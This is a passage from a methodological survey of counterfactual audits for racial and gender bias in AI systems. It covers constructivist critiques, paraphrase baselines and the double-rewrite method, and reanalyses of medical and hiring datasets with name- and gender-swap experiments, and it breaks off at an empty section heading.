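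Hu (2026), in *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, a rough workshop draft, challenges the hope that experts can first establish what race causes and leave the moral judgement to others. Hu sets out a dilemma. One option is to define the effect of race as whatever remains when everything else is equal. But every effect passes through intermediate steps. Race may affect a hiring decision through the employer's hostility, and that hostility could be counted as part of "everything else". A researcher who keeps removing such steps will find no effect of race, even when the employer is bigoted. The other option is to stop at some point, but this requires a positive account of how race works in hiring, and Hu argues that such accounts contain moral judgements.

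Hu's example is a firm that recruits through its employees' friends, in a country where friendships are racially segregated. The researcher should let access to these networks vary with race if it is one of the ways race affects hiring, and hold it equal if it is a separate matter. Hu thinks data alone cannot settle which it is, because the answer depends partly on who is responsible for the segregated networks. Experts then make moral choices as if they were technical ones, and members of the public have to restate a moral objection in terms of causal inference before anyone will consider it.

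Greiner has argued that judges, lawyers and laypeople can discuss the choices behind a causal analysis. Hu doubts they will often learn about those choices or be able to contest them. Both positions allow a modest kind of separation, in which a researcher reports the hiring gap with access to networks held equal and the gap with access left to vary, and labels each one. Neither number depends on a view about responsibility, but choosing which one to call "the effect of race" does.

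### Race as a higher level of description

Mossé and colleagues defend causal models even while accepting, at least for the sake of argument, that names and colleges may be part of race. They trace the modularity problem to the assumption, shared by the critics and many defenders of these models, that all the variables belong in one model at one level of detail.

In their example, a bird pecks at anything red. A graph that contained both "red" and "crimson" would not be modular, because nobody can turn an object from red to blue and leave it crimson. The two variables can instead go in separate models, one connecting the exact shade to the pecking and the other connecting the broad colour to it. An *alignment* links the two models by assigning each detailed value to a general one, so that crimson and scarlet count as red, and cyan and turquoise count as blue.

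Race becomes the general variable in the same way. The detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, schooling, work and social position. A theory of how society constructs race supplies the alignment, which assigns a race based on these details. Changing someone's race means changing the details enough that the alignment assigns a different one. Name and race still cannot vary independently, but this is no more of a problem than it is for crimson and red.

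A résumé gives only some of these details, so many different people could have the same one. Mossé and colleagues consider all the people who could have sent a résumé headed "Greg", and all those who could have sent the same résumé headed "Jamal". Most people in the first set may be White and most in the second Black. Swapping the name changes which set the employer is considering. If the alignment is causally consistent, as it is for the bird, the change in callbacks equals the effect of race.

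Mossé and colleagues admit that much depends on this condition. Changing "Harvard" to "Howard" changes the likely race of the applicant, as does changing "Greg" to "Jamal", but the two changes may alter callbacks by different amounts. If so, there is no single effect of race to report until someone decides how to combine the two amounts. They leave open whether any alignment can hold even approximately across different settings.

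Early evidence suggests that a language model's response to one cue for a group often doesn't carry over to other cues for the same group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) remarks that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute".

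Causal consistency would not be enough, because the comparison also has to involve people whose treatment matters morally. There may be few or no people called Jamal with a given résumé. Mossé and colleagues don't think a rare combination is always a bad test. An auditor may compare Black students from mostly White schools with their White classmates because the auditor believes they deserve the same opportunities. But finding no gap shows there is no discrimination only if the study has covered every comparison that matters.

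This helps with deciding what to hold fixed. Suppose a man and a woman go to job interviews in skirts and makeup, with the same résumé and the same answers. A critic may say that this fails to test for gender discrimination, because norms about dress are part of gender. Mossé and colleagues reply that the auditor may want to know how employers treat men who defy those norms compared with women who follow them. That auditor keeps the skirts the same because dress is part of gender. An auditor can therefore hold a feature fixed even if it is part of gender, though any feature varied along with gender must be part of it.

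The U.S. Supreme Court faced the same choice in *Bostock* when it applied its "but for" test to a man fired for being gay. The majority held his attraction to men fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired. The dissenting justices held fixed the fact that he was gay and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

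Mossé and colleagues also criticize the rival solutions. They argue that the modularity problem recurs when race is replaced with perceived race, because perceptions of race are tied to perceptions of names and schools. Weinberger's account avoids the problem if names, universities and social standing are all signals of race and not parts of it, but race then consists only of appearance and ancestry. That is an objection only for someone who holds the broader theory of race, and Weinberger need not hold it.

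Mossé and colleagues concede one more point to the critics. We can explain why a child called Oona isn't allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* by saying that she would be allowed to if she were an adult, or that she would be if society had different rules about childhood. Claims about discrimination can likewise be about a person's race as society now defines it, or about the norms that define it. Mossé and colleagues regard both kinds of claim as causal. An audit that edits files addresses only the first kind, because changing Brooks's application doesn't change what being Black means in the United States.

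### A constructivist method for empirical work

Rose starts from premises similar to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's and arrives at research methods. In Rose's model, a decision-maker observes a person's characteristics X and forms a judgement r(X), between 0 and 1, of how White or Black the person seems. The decision-maker then chooses the action a that gives the highest value of

U(a, r(X), X)

Discrimination is hard to measure because X appears twice in this formula. An employer who rejects a Howard graduate may be reacting to the college or to the race it suggests, and data on the employer's choices cannot separate the two without a further assumption. Rose agrees with the critics that no experiment, even a hypothetical one, could measure the effect of race with all else equal.

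Rose suggests two kinds of assumption that would make progress possible. The first is that a particular cue changes r(X) but should not otherwise matter. Names are the usual choice, but Doleac and Stein placed classified advertisements for iPods that showed the product in a light-skinned or a dark-skinned hand. The second is that one quantity ought to decide the outcome. Goncalves and Mello compared drivers whom the Florida Highway Patrol had caught at the same speed, and found that officers were less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers. Their conclusion assumes that other factors, such as a driver's attitude, are either irrelevant or unrelated to perceived race.

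Rose concedes the critics' main point by calling the second kind of assumption a normative exercise and saying there is no uncontroversial place to draw the line between racial and non-racial characteristics. But a researcher can defend such an assumption in a sentence or two, and readers who reject it know exactly what they disagree with.

### Which lines change with the name

Brooks's application has a name, a college, a neighbourhood and a career gap. Which of these lines should change depends on what the auditor wants to find out.

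| Question | Name | College | Neighbourhood | Career gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system judge this record differently when the applicant seems White? | Changes | Stays Howard | Stays Anacostia | Same words |
| Does it mark down qualifications and places associated with Black Americans? | Changes | Changes to a college of equal standing | Changes to a mostly White area of similar cost | Same words |
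| Does it pass on the results of earlier disadvantage? | Changes | Follows a stated causal model | Follows a stated causal model | Follows a stated causal model |

The first comparison produces a White graduate of Howard who lives in Anacostia. She is as unexpected as the White arrestee in Brownsville, and the system may respond to how unusual she is. An auditor can check for this by also putting Brooks's name on a typical White applicant's file, with Maryland and Bethesda in it. If the gap changes a great deal, the system is responding both to the name and to how well it fits the rest of the file.

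The second comparison avoids the oddity, but someone has to decide which college is equivalent to Howard. A college ranking might undervalue Howard because of the same bias the audit is meant to detect.

Either way, the career gap should keep its original wording. A constructivist would expect that a system might interpret "two years caring for my mother" differently for Brooks and for Sullivan, and this is among the differences the audit should catch. When the language model wrote "planned family leave" for Sullivan, it added its own associations with a White woman's career gap to the file, and the audited system never processed the original words. So the claim that race shapes how people interpret a career gap does not justify letting a generator rewrite the description of one.

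In many generated audits the generator makes these decisions. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes a prompt for editing questions from a test of social bias. The prompt tells a language model which "concept" to change and to leave the rest of the question the same. The same model then comments on whether its new version is coherent and answers yes or no. A model that checks for coherence may well rate a White resident of Anacostia with a Howard degree as less coherent than one from Bethesda. An auditor who discards incoherent files would then lose the first comparison in the table without deciding to.

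A court may want to know who decided which group each person belongs to. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case in which the U.S. Department of Justice sued a North Carolina sheriff for discriminating against Latinos. The department's expert had hired two observers to sit in parked cars and record which passing drivers looked Hispanic. In 2015 the judge excluded the expert's evidence because the observers had used no stated standard, and the department lost. Using a model instead of the observers would not have supplied a standard.

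The constructivist critique does not invalidate an audit in which the auditor lists the changes and explains why the two applicants deserve the same result. If the system then prefers Sullivan, the auditor has found a fault in how it treats two specified files, and none of the critics denies that such a finding can matter. But the auditor cannot call the gap the effect of race itself without defending an account of what race includes. A gap of zero does not clear the system either, since a system that ignores names may still penalise a degree from Howard. The critique is strongest against audits in which a generator rewrites a file "as a White applicant" and nobody records what changed, because nobody can then say which two applicants the audit compared or why they should have received the same result.

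## The view that every edit is a bundle of changes

On this view, no edit alters an attribute by itself. Even when an auditor changes only the name on Lakeisha Brooks's application, the system's output may change just because the wording did. The auditor should therefore measure how much of the difference in output comes from the other changes in the bundle.

### One treatment, many versions

Epidemiologists met this problem in medicine. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of a hospital with several surgeons. If a patient would survive an operation by one surgeon and die after an operation by another, nobody can say what would happen to that patient "under surgery". Let Y(a, k) be the patient's outcome under treatment a in version k. Researchers can ignore the versions only if

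Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every patient and any two versions k and k′

VanderWeele calls this condition *treatment variation irrelevance*. The bird that pecks at crimson and scarlet alike satisfies it. A *compound treatment* is one that people can carry out in many ways, which may have different results. Hernán and VanderWeele give "prevention of obesity" as an example in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011).

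A compound treatment can still have an average effect. VanderWeele and Hernán show that in a randomised trial the usual difference between two averages still has a clear meaning. It compares giving everyone one treatment with giving everyone the other, when each patient receives the version the hospital would normally choose. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon may want this number. But it depends on how the hospital assigns versions. If doctors rarely use the best version of the treatment with the worse average, giving everyone that version might produce better results than the other treatment.

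In a generated audit, the bundle of changes depends on the generator. Suppose a hiring system scores applications from 0 to 1. Presenting a Black applicant as White raises the score by 0.01 if only the name changes, and by 0.06 if the generator also turns a career gap into "planned family leave". One generator rewrites the career gap in 20 percent of files, and its audit reports an average score increase of 0.02. Another rewrites it in 80 percent of files, and its audit of the same system reports 0.05.

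In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, Pearl denies that multiple versions of a treatment damage the logic of counterfactuals. Under the consistency rule, a patient who took a treatment and recovered would also have recovered "had he taken the treatment". Pearl argues that this rule is a theorem and needs no change even when different versions have side effects. An auditor can accept this, because versions cause trouble only when the auditor labels Sullivan's file "White applicant" and expects the result to hold for other files with the same label.

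Yang and colleagues take three possible responses from this literature. Auditors can refine the edit until the remaining versions no longer matter, vary the wording and show that the effect is stable, or average over versions and state what the average means. Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging. They estimate how much an edit of a given size would move the output if it carried no demographic information, and test whether the demographic edit moves it more. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) takes another approach and works out how far a conclusion depends on the consistency assumption.

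### Comparing a demographic edit with a paraphrase

Generative models can be sensitive to trivial changes in wording. Vladimirova and colleagues cite a study in which replacing "a person" with "one person" in a prompt changed the demographic mix of the people in generated pictures. Coupled sampling cannot remove this sensitivity, because it matches the randomness in two runs but leaves the wording different.

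Yang and colleagues therefore build a *paraphrase baseline*, the change in output that follows a rewording with the same meaning. For each file, they proceed as follows:

1. They measure the share of tokens that the demographic edit changes.
2. They have GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, paraphrase the original while changing about the same share of tokens. The model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point. If it fails, they keep the closest attempt that doesn't exceed the target.
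3. They run the audited system on the original, the demographic edit and the paraphrase.
4. They calculate how far each new version moved the output, and subtract.

The result for file i is

Δᵢ = d(original, demographic edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

where d is a distance between two sets of answer probabilities. Their preferred distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A paired t-test then shows whether the average Δ is larger than chance would explain.

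The paraphrases change the same number of tokens as the edits they are compared with, because paraphrasing more tokens changes more of a model's answers. When 5 percent of the tokens in a set of medical cases were paraphrased, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6 percent of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home. When 60 percent were paraphrased, it changed 14 percent. A one-word gender swap would look harmless if it were compared with a paraphrase of that size.

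In one of their examples, a 28-year-old woman writes that her arms sometimes ache when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of 58 tokens, and the matched paraphrase also changes one, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one.

The simplest way to compare outputs is the *flip rate*, the share of cases in which the answer changes. It misses any shift that leaves the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95 to 85 percent. It also works poorly when a model almost always gives the same answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases when asked whether the patient needed resources such as laboratory tests, so small edits hardly ever changed its answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence detects these smaller shifts in probability.

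Both measures are *unsigned*: they record how much the output changed but not which way. To measure direction, Yang and colleagues code a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1, then fit

output after the swap − output after the paraphrase = β × direction + noise

The coefficient β is the average shift in the output, in log-odds, that goes with a swap to female. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one answer's probability to the other's. A shift of −0.5 takes an answer from 50 percent to about 38 percent, and a shift of +1 takes it from 50 to about 73 percent.

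### What the reanalyses found

Yang and colleagues applied the method to five existing datasets:

| Dataset | Cases | Kind of measure | Demographic edit compared with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, 8B model | 919 | Unsigned | 14.9% of answers flip against 14.1%; difference not significant |
| MedQA, 70B model | 919 | Unsigned | 7.4% against 6.0%; significant (p = 0.038) |
| MedPerturb | 100 | Unsigned | 5 of 120 tests significant, none of them for gender |
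| Q-Pain | 50 | Signed | None of 6 tests significant |
| DiscrimEval | 70 | Unsigned | 0 of 14 contrasts significant on either model |
| Bias in Bios | 4,472 | Signed | Shift of about −0.5 log-odds for women |

Yang and colleagues took MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, removed those in which gender matters clinically, and swapped the patient's gender in the rest. The smaller model changed about 137 answers (14.9 percent) after the swap and about 130 when the questions were paraphrased instead. An auditor who reported only the 14.9 percent would have made gender look far more important than it was. The larger model changed fewer answers in both conditions, but gender had a detectable extra effect, so the results do not show that gender had no effect.

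Abinitha Gourabathina and other researchers published the MedPerturb dataset in 2025 and reported that changes of gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests, combining the four edits and five measures with the two Llama 3.1 models and three triage questions from their repetition test. All five significant results came from colorful language on the smaller model.

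The figure of 5 in 120 slightly exaggerates how much they tested, because the five measures describe the same answers. There were 24 separate comparisons, and the significant results came from two of them. Half of the comparisons concerned gender, and none concerned race.

They also compared the effect of each edit with that of adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence at the start: "A family member came with me to the appointment." Against this smaller change, both styles had many significant effects, but gender still had none. The paraphrases for the two styles often changed too little to be a fair match. Where an edit changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target. In the aching arms case, the colorful language edit made 222 token changes, and the closest acceptable paraphrase made 142. For gender, 196 of 200 paraphrases matched, so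 poor matching cannot explain the null results.

Q-Pain contains 50 descriptions of patients in pain, with blanks for race, gender and name. In the original study, the old OpenAI model GPT-2 Large denied pain treatment more often to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues found 5 significant differences among 28 pairs of groups, and for 4 of them, paraphrasing alone also had a significant effect.

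The signed test is more informative because two significant effects can still differ in size or direction. After the change from White to Asian, GPT-2's log-odds of granting treatment were 0.087 lower than after an added fixed sentence, a significant difference. They were only 0.004 lower than after a matched paraphrase of the White patient's case, which is good evidence for the paraphrase explanation in this comparison.

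The signed tests were one-sided, though, so they could detect only a model that denied treatment more often to non-White patients. For GPT-2, the test comparing Black patients with the paraphrase had a p-value of 0.999, so a test in the other direction would have given about 0.001. GPT-2 denied treatment less often to Black patients than to White patients in the paraphrased text. An audit of unequal treatment should test both directions or report the signed estimate.

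Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models short professional biographies from Bias in Bios and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger, relative to the paraphrase. The evidence for this shift was very strong, but the gender swap flipped less than 1 percent more answers than the paraphrase did. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so half a unit rarely changed the answer. The same shift could matter in a task where many cases are close to the decision threshold.

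### Equal amounts of change can hide a bias

MedQA's 14.9 and 14.1 percent invite the conclusion that the model reacts to gender just as it reacts to any rewording. The flip rates alone don't support it. Suppose that a system marks 100 care notes as urgent or not, and that an auditor changes the patient in each from a man to a woman:

| | Changed to a woman | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent becomes not urgent | 12 | 7 |
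| Not urgent becomes urgent | 2 | 7 |
| Flip rate | 14% | 14% |
| Net change in urgent cases | −10 | 0 |

The flip rates are identical, but ten fewer women than men receive urgent attention. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur in about 1.3 percent of audits. The unsigned tests ignore the direction of flips, so they treat a bias, which pushes answers one way, the same as paraphrasing, which may change them either way.

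The direction has to refer to the group, because many datasets contain both men and women. When an auditor swaps everyone's gender, a bias against women makes the former men worse off and the former women better off, and the two changes can cancel in the overall average. Coding the swaps as +1 and −1 prevents that. In MedQA the auditor would also have to define a direction for the answers, since one diagnosis is not higher or lower than another. The auditor could reasonably use changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

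This problem matters most for DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender appear in the prompt. Researchers had used it to report discrimination by Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Yang and colleagues ran it on the two Llama models and compared each of 14 profiles with a White man of 60. On the larger model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, and giving the age as 100 instead of 60 lowered them by 0.72. None of the comparisons passed any of the five tests against the paraphrase baseline.

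All five tests were unsigned. Yang and colleagues explain that each profile is a comparison with one reference, so the regression from Bias in Bios "does not apply as directly". But they had the log-odds for the reference, the changed profile and the paraphrase in every scenario. They could have run a signed test by subtracting the paraphrase's log-odds from the changed profile's and testing whether the average difference was zero. The published results give the average shift for each profile but not for the paraphrases. If the paraphrases averaged close to zero, the shift of +1.00 for Black applicants could be a real tendency, but if they averaged close to +1.00, the result would resemble the one for Asian patients in GPT-2. We can't tell which is the case from the finding of 0 in 14.

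The same reference profile appears in all 14 contrasts, so a quirk in how the model handles that profile would affect every one. An auditor could check this by repeating the test with another reference. Yang and colleagues present the result as a re-analysis on different models, which does not contradict the earlier finding about Claude 2.0.

### How sensitive the tests are

Yang and colleagues checked whether the tests detect a strong effect and ignore an irrelevant one. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87 percent of cases and the larger one in 96 percent, and every measure detected the difference. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. For the smaller model, four measures showed no effect beyond the paraphrase baseline, and the fifth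 was barely significant (p = 0.046).

An edit's effect is easiest to detect when the model is asked to name the attribute that changed. Most biases would be far weaker, so Yang and colleagues also simulated effects of known size. The Jensen–Shannon divergence detected moderate effects well, while the flip rate usually missed them. When there was no effect, the tests gave a false alarm about 4 percent of the time, close to the intended 5 percent.

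In these simulations, however, an effect consisted of random shifts centred on zero, which pushed some cases towards "yes" and others towards "no". The simulations therefore show that the tests can detect an edit that scatters the answers more widely than a paraphrase does, but not how well they detect a small push in the same direction in every case.

The samples were also small. On MedPerturb, the only significant difference in flip rates was an excess of 17 percentage points. On MedQA, calculating roughly from the p-values, the extra flips due to gender could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points for the smaller model and from about 0 to +3 for the larger one. So the two results are compatible, although only one is significant.

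Yang and colleagues ask readers to treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from the baseline, and not necessarily as the absence of an effect. Their corrections for multiple testing reduce false alarms, which suits an auditor trying to show that a system is biased. To clear a system of bias, an auditor instead needs to set a limit on tolerable bias in advance and test enough cases to show that the effect is below it.

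The paraphrase baseline may be too high. "Fairly intense" can mean something slightly stronger than "somewhat intense", and a doctor could reasonably respond to the difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning. When a paraphrase changes the meaning, the effect of the demographic edit has to exceed a real medical effect to count as significant, so the test may miss a bias. Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't solve this, because a gender swap may only replace "F" with "M", while the paraphrase has to change some other word, which may matter more.

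An unstable system is a problem even when the audit finds no bias. A model that changes 14 percent of its answers to medical questions after a light rewording is unreliable for both men and women.

The language-model rewrite of Brooks's application, with its new college and improved career gap, may well pass the test. It could have a larger effect than a paraphrase of the same length because the paraphrase keeps the college and the meaning of the gap. The auditor would then know that something in the bundle has an effect beyond ordinary rewording, but not that race does. The baseline works best when the demographic edit is small and its parts are easy to list, as in a name swap, and it is least informative for long rewrites, where auditors need it most.

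### Rewriting the rewrite

A generator's habits can also bias the comparison. If it corrects spelling whenever it rewrites a file, the rewritten version will score higher for reasons unrelated to the person's group. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove the bias from such habits without listing them. They audited *reward models*, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They wanted to know how much a reward model favours a particular attribute, such as a positive tone.

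They have a generator rewrite each text to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. The comparison uses the two rewritten texts and leaves the original out. Let Re(y, 1) be text y after the generator has been told to add the attribute, and Re(y, 0) the text after it has been told to remove it. If R is the score, the estimate is

- for a text that had the attribute: R( Re(Re(y, 0), 1) ) − R( Re(y, 0) )
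- for a text that lacked it: R( Re(y, 1) ) − R( Re(Re(y, 1), 0) )

averaged over the texts. The two averages can differ substantially, so an auditor has to choose between them or combine them. In an audit of race, one would describe what happens when the generator presents Black applicants as White, and the other what happens when it presents White applicants as Black.

Suppose Brooks's application contains typing errors and scores 0.50. Presenting Brooks as White would by itself raise the score by 0.02, and correcting the errors would raise it by 0.08.

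| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, Black applicant, with errors | 0.50 |
| Rewritten as a White applicant, errors repaired | 0.60 |
| Rewritten again as a Black applicant, errors still repaired | 0.58 |

Comparing the original with one rewrite gives a gap of 0.10, five times the true effect, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.02. The original and the final version differ by 0.08, which is the effect of rewriting without changing race and works like a paraphrase baseline from the same generator. Reber and colleagues subtract scores, which preserves the direction of the effect, whereas Yang and colleagues subtract amounts of change.

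They prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

- The generator's off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. It is as likely to fix errors when it adds the attribute as when it removes it.
- The score is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on whatever the generator never alters, and another that depends on the features it may alter. These parts do not interact.

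Under these assumptions, the off-target features of both rewritten texts come from the same distribution. On average, these features therefore contribute equally to both scores, and their effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from the other. Reber and colleagues stress that the assumptions are merely sufficient, and that the theorem shows only that imperfect rewrites can sometimes give a correct estimate.

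To test the method on a case where they knew the answer, the researchers measured how much a reward model's scores for film reviews depended on whether the review began with a vowel, which should have no effect. They then added typing errors to the reviews that began with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across all the reviews, adding more errors made the estimate from one rewrite steadily more negative, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

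In another experiment, they used a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative and ought to ignore length. As they made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive, the estimated effect of length grew in a plain comparison of long and short reviews, and drifted below zero with one rewrite. With two rewrites, the estimate again stayed close to zero.

They then measured the effects of sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness on leading reward models. The plain comparison had greatly exaggerated the effect of length. One model, designed partly to reduce a preference for long answers, had improved less than it seemed.

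### Whether demographic rewrites meet the assumptions

Reber and colleagues did not test race, gender or age. The assumption about direction is plausible for typing errors, which a generator will probably fix whichever way it rewrites a text. It is less plausible for tone, vocabulary and achievements, which language models may associate with particular groups. Suppose that the polish a generator adds is worth 0.08 when it writes for a White applicant and only 0.03 when it writes for a Black one. The two rewrites of Brooks's application then score 0.60 and 0.53, and the estimate is 0.07 when the true effect is 0.02. In general,

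estimate = true effect + (off-target change in one direction − off-target change in the other)

The double rewrite removes whatever the generator does to everyone and keeps whatever it does to one group more than the other.

VanderWeele and Hernán describe how patients of two races may receive the same treatment equally often but in versions of different quality, so that a gap in their health remains. Similarly, an auditor whose generator writes better prose for one group would create a gap in the results and attribute it to the audited system.

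One published example shows how the assumption fails. The original text listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do for a graduate. Told to make the text negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree "is unable to" do these things, and when told to make it positive again, it restored the claim. The reward model scored the three versions 0.107, 0.039 and 0.109, so the method attributes the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment. But the negative version also made a different factual claim, and the reward model may have been responding to that. Because only one of the two rewrites contained the changed claim, subtracting their scores could not remove any effect it had.

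The method sorts a generator's edits by whether the generator reverses them. Suppose the first rewrite moves Brooks from Howard to Maryland and from Anacostia to Bethesda. The generator then receives only Sullivan's file, with an instruction to present her as a Black applicant. If it leaves Maryland in place, the college is the same in both versions and drops out of the comparison. If it chooses Howard again, the college counts as part of the effect of race. Constructivists and their critics disagree about whether a college belongs to an applicant's race, and under this method the answer would depend on which college the generator tends to choose.

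The final version may also have little in common with Brooks, because it is the generator's idea of a Black applicant with Sullivan's record. If the generator relies on stereotypes, the auditor will compare a stereotyped White applicant with a stereotyped Black one. This risk is greatest when the original file gives no sign of the person's group. Reber and colleagues met a similar problem with texts that had no sentiment. In a neutral question about folding clothes, two rewrites changed "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size". The researchers avoided such datasets, but auditors testing for racial bias may not be able to, because many real files do not mention race and a generator told to add it has to invent the cues.

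The parts of the score may interact even if the generator is even-handed. Bertrand and Mullainathan's results suggest that they did for human employers, since the gap in callbacks was 4.09 percentage points among higher-quality résumés and 2.31 among lower-quality ones. If an AI system behaved the same way, a generator that improved every application would raise the measured gap. The double rewrite would then correctly measure discrimination among polished applications, but the result might be a poor guide to discrimination among the applications the system receives.

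All the rewritten files are available, so an auditor can look for these failures before running the audited system by comparing the White and Black versions for length, spelling, adjectives and stated achievements. Any consistent difference is evidence against the assumption about direction, unless the auditor is prepared to defend it as part of the treatment. Grading rewrites one at a time is a weaker check, because a generator could score well on every file and still be slightly warmer towards one group. *RewardExplainer* (2026) graded rewrites this way, using two OpenAI models to score each one from 1 to 10 on whether it made the requested change and kept the rest.

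Small differences of this kind matter more when the effect being measured is small. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to correct the judgments of language models that grade other models' work. It allows for rewrites that accidentally alter what the judge should assess or add unrequested changes, and it proves an upper bound on the resulting error. The bound grows with the size of these flaws relative to the intended change. A sentiment rewrite can change much of a text, so a little uneven polish may not matter. In the Brooks example, however, uneven polish had an effect of 0.05, while race had an effect of 0.02.

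## Evidence from text: names, templates, rewriting and dialect

Experiments on language models show that swapping a name changes several things at once, even though it is one of the smallest edits an auditor can make to a text and auditors often treat it as the cleanest. They also show that some apparent responses to a name arise because the model gives different answers to the same text. Templates, rewrites and changes of dialect alter more of the text and cause further problems.

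### Separating the name from the gender word

Young and Matthews built their triage audit from the emergency records of a Boston hospital. The complaints, vital signs and medications are real, but the records contain no names, so the researchers added first names to match each patient's gender and race. Their main edit changed the name and the gender word together. For two of their five models, they also changed each one alone. For example, one edit changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and another replaced "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", also a Black woman's name.

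The table shows how often each edit changed the urgency level. The ratio is the number of changes that left the woman's version less urgent divided by the number that left the man's version less urgent, so 1 means the two were equally common.

| What differs between the two versions | DeepSeek-V3.1: levels changed | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio | Gemini-3-Flash: levels changed | Gemini-3-Flash: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
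| Name and gender word | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender word only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | – | 18.5% | – |
| Name, age and gender removed from both | 11.9% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.22 |

The last row comes from a "blind" prompt that Young and Matthews designed to reduce bias by removing the patient's name, age and gender. It also tests consistency, because the two versions of a patient's file should then be identical unless a gendered word remains in the clinical notes. DeepSeek still gave different urgency levels to 11.9 percent of these pairs, although the researchers had turned off random sampling. Its 12.0 percent for the full swap is therefore no evidence that it responds to gender, and its 9.9 percent for Keisha and Aaliyah is no evidence that it responds to names.

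The ratio is still informative, because random changes should fall equally on women and men. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 8.2 percent of pairs and the man less urgent in about 3.8 percent, a ratio of 2.15 and a net gap of 4.4 points. When only the gender word changed, the net gap was about 2.4 points. Changing the name to match seems to have made the patient's gender clearer, since a man called Keisha is a mixed signal. The pattern was strongest for chest pain, where 91 changes went against the woman and 10 against the man.

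With Gemini, changing only the name or only the gender word seemed to alter more answers than changing both. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the gender steadies the model's answers. However, they ran Gemini's main audit through one hosting service and its single-edit tests through another. The single-edit tests produced exactly one output per pair for each edit, so the researchers evidently did not rerun the original files on the second service. Each comparison may therefore include a change of service as well as a change of wording. That would explain why three very different edits (the third removed the name and gender but kept the age) all changed between 18.0 and 19.2 percent of the answers. DeepSeek's tests all ran on one service, so its results are safer to rely on.

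### Names against nonsense

If a model responds to any unfamiliar string of letters, an audit that only compares names will record the response as bias. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, Kong (2026) examined this in the search model ColBERTv2, which compares each word of a query with every word of a document, keeps the best match for each query word, and adds up the matches. Kong wrote 14 short professional profiles, filled them with 120 pairs of names, and scored them against queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" for 33 professions, for a total of 55,440 tests. In one test, replacing Neha with Jasmine raised a doctor's score from 2.47 to 2.72.

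In a smaller panel, Kong made other substitutions and measured how far each one moved the score, as a share of the average score. Swapping names moved it by 11.4 percent and invented strings by 13.7 percent, so a nonsense word affected the score at least as much as a different name did. Numerals moved it by 1.5 percent, and adjectives and institution names by 3 to 5 percent.

The panel had only five pairs for each kind of substitution, and an invented string may remove the only sign that the profile describes a person. Kong therefore doesn't conclude that the model is unbiased. Kong also tried to predict how much a name would affect the scores of small words such as "who" and "is", using only data on the other 59 names. The race and gender associated with the name explained about 11 percent of the variation, and fragments of its spelling explained about 13 percent. Spelling and ethnicity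 are correlated, so these figures don't show which one the model responds to.

The Keisha and Aaliyah edit suggests that swapping names within a group is a better control than nonsense. Such swaps show how much the output changes when the name changes but the group does not, just as a paraphrase baseline shows the effect of wording. An auditor would have reason to suspect a group effect only when swaps between groups change the output more, or more consistently in one direction, than swaps within them.

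### How a model splits up a name

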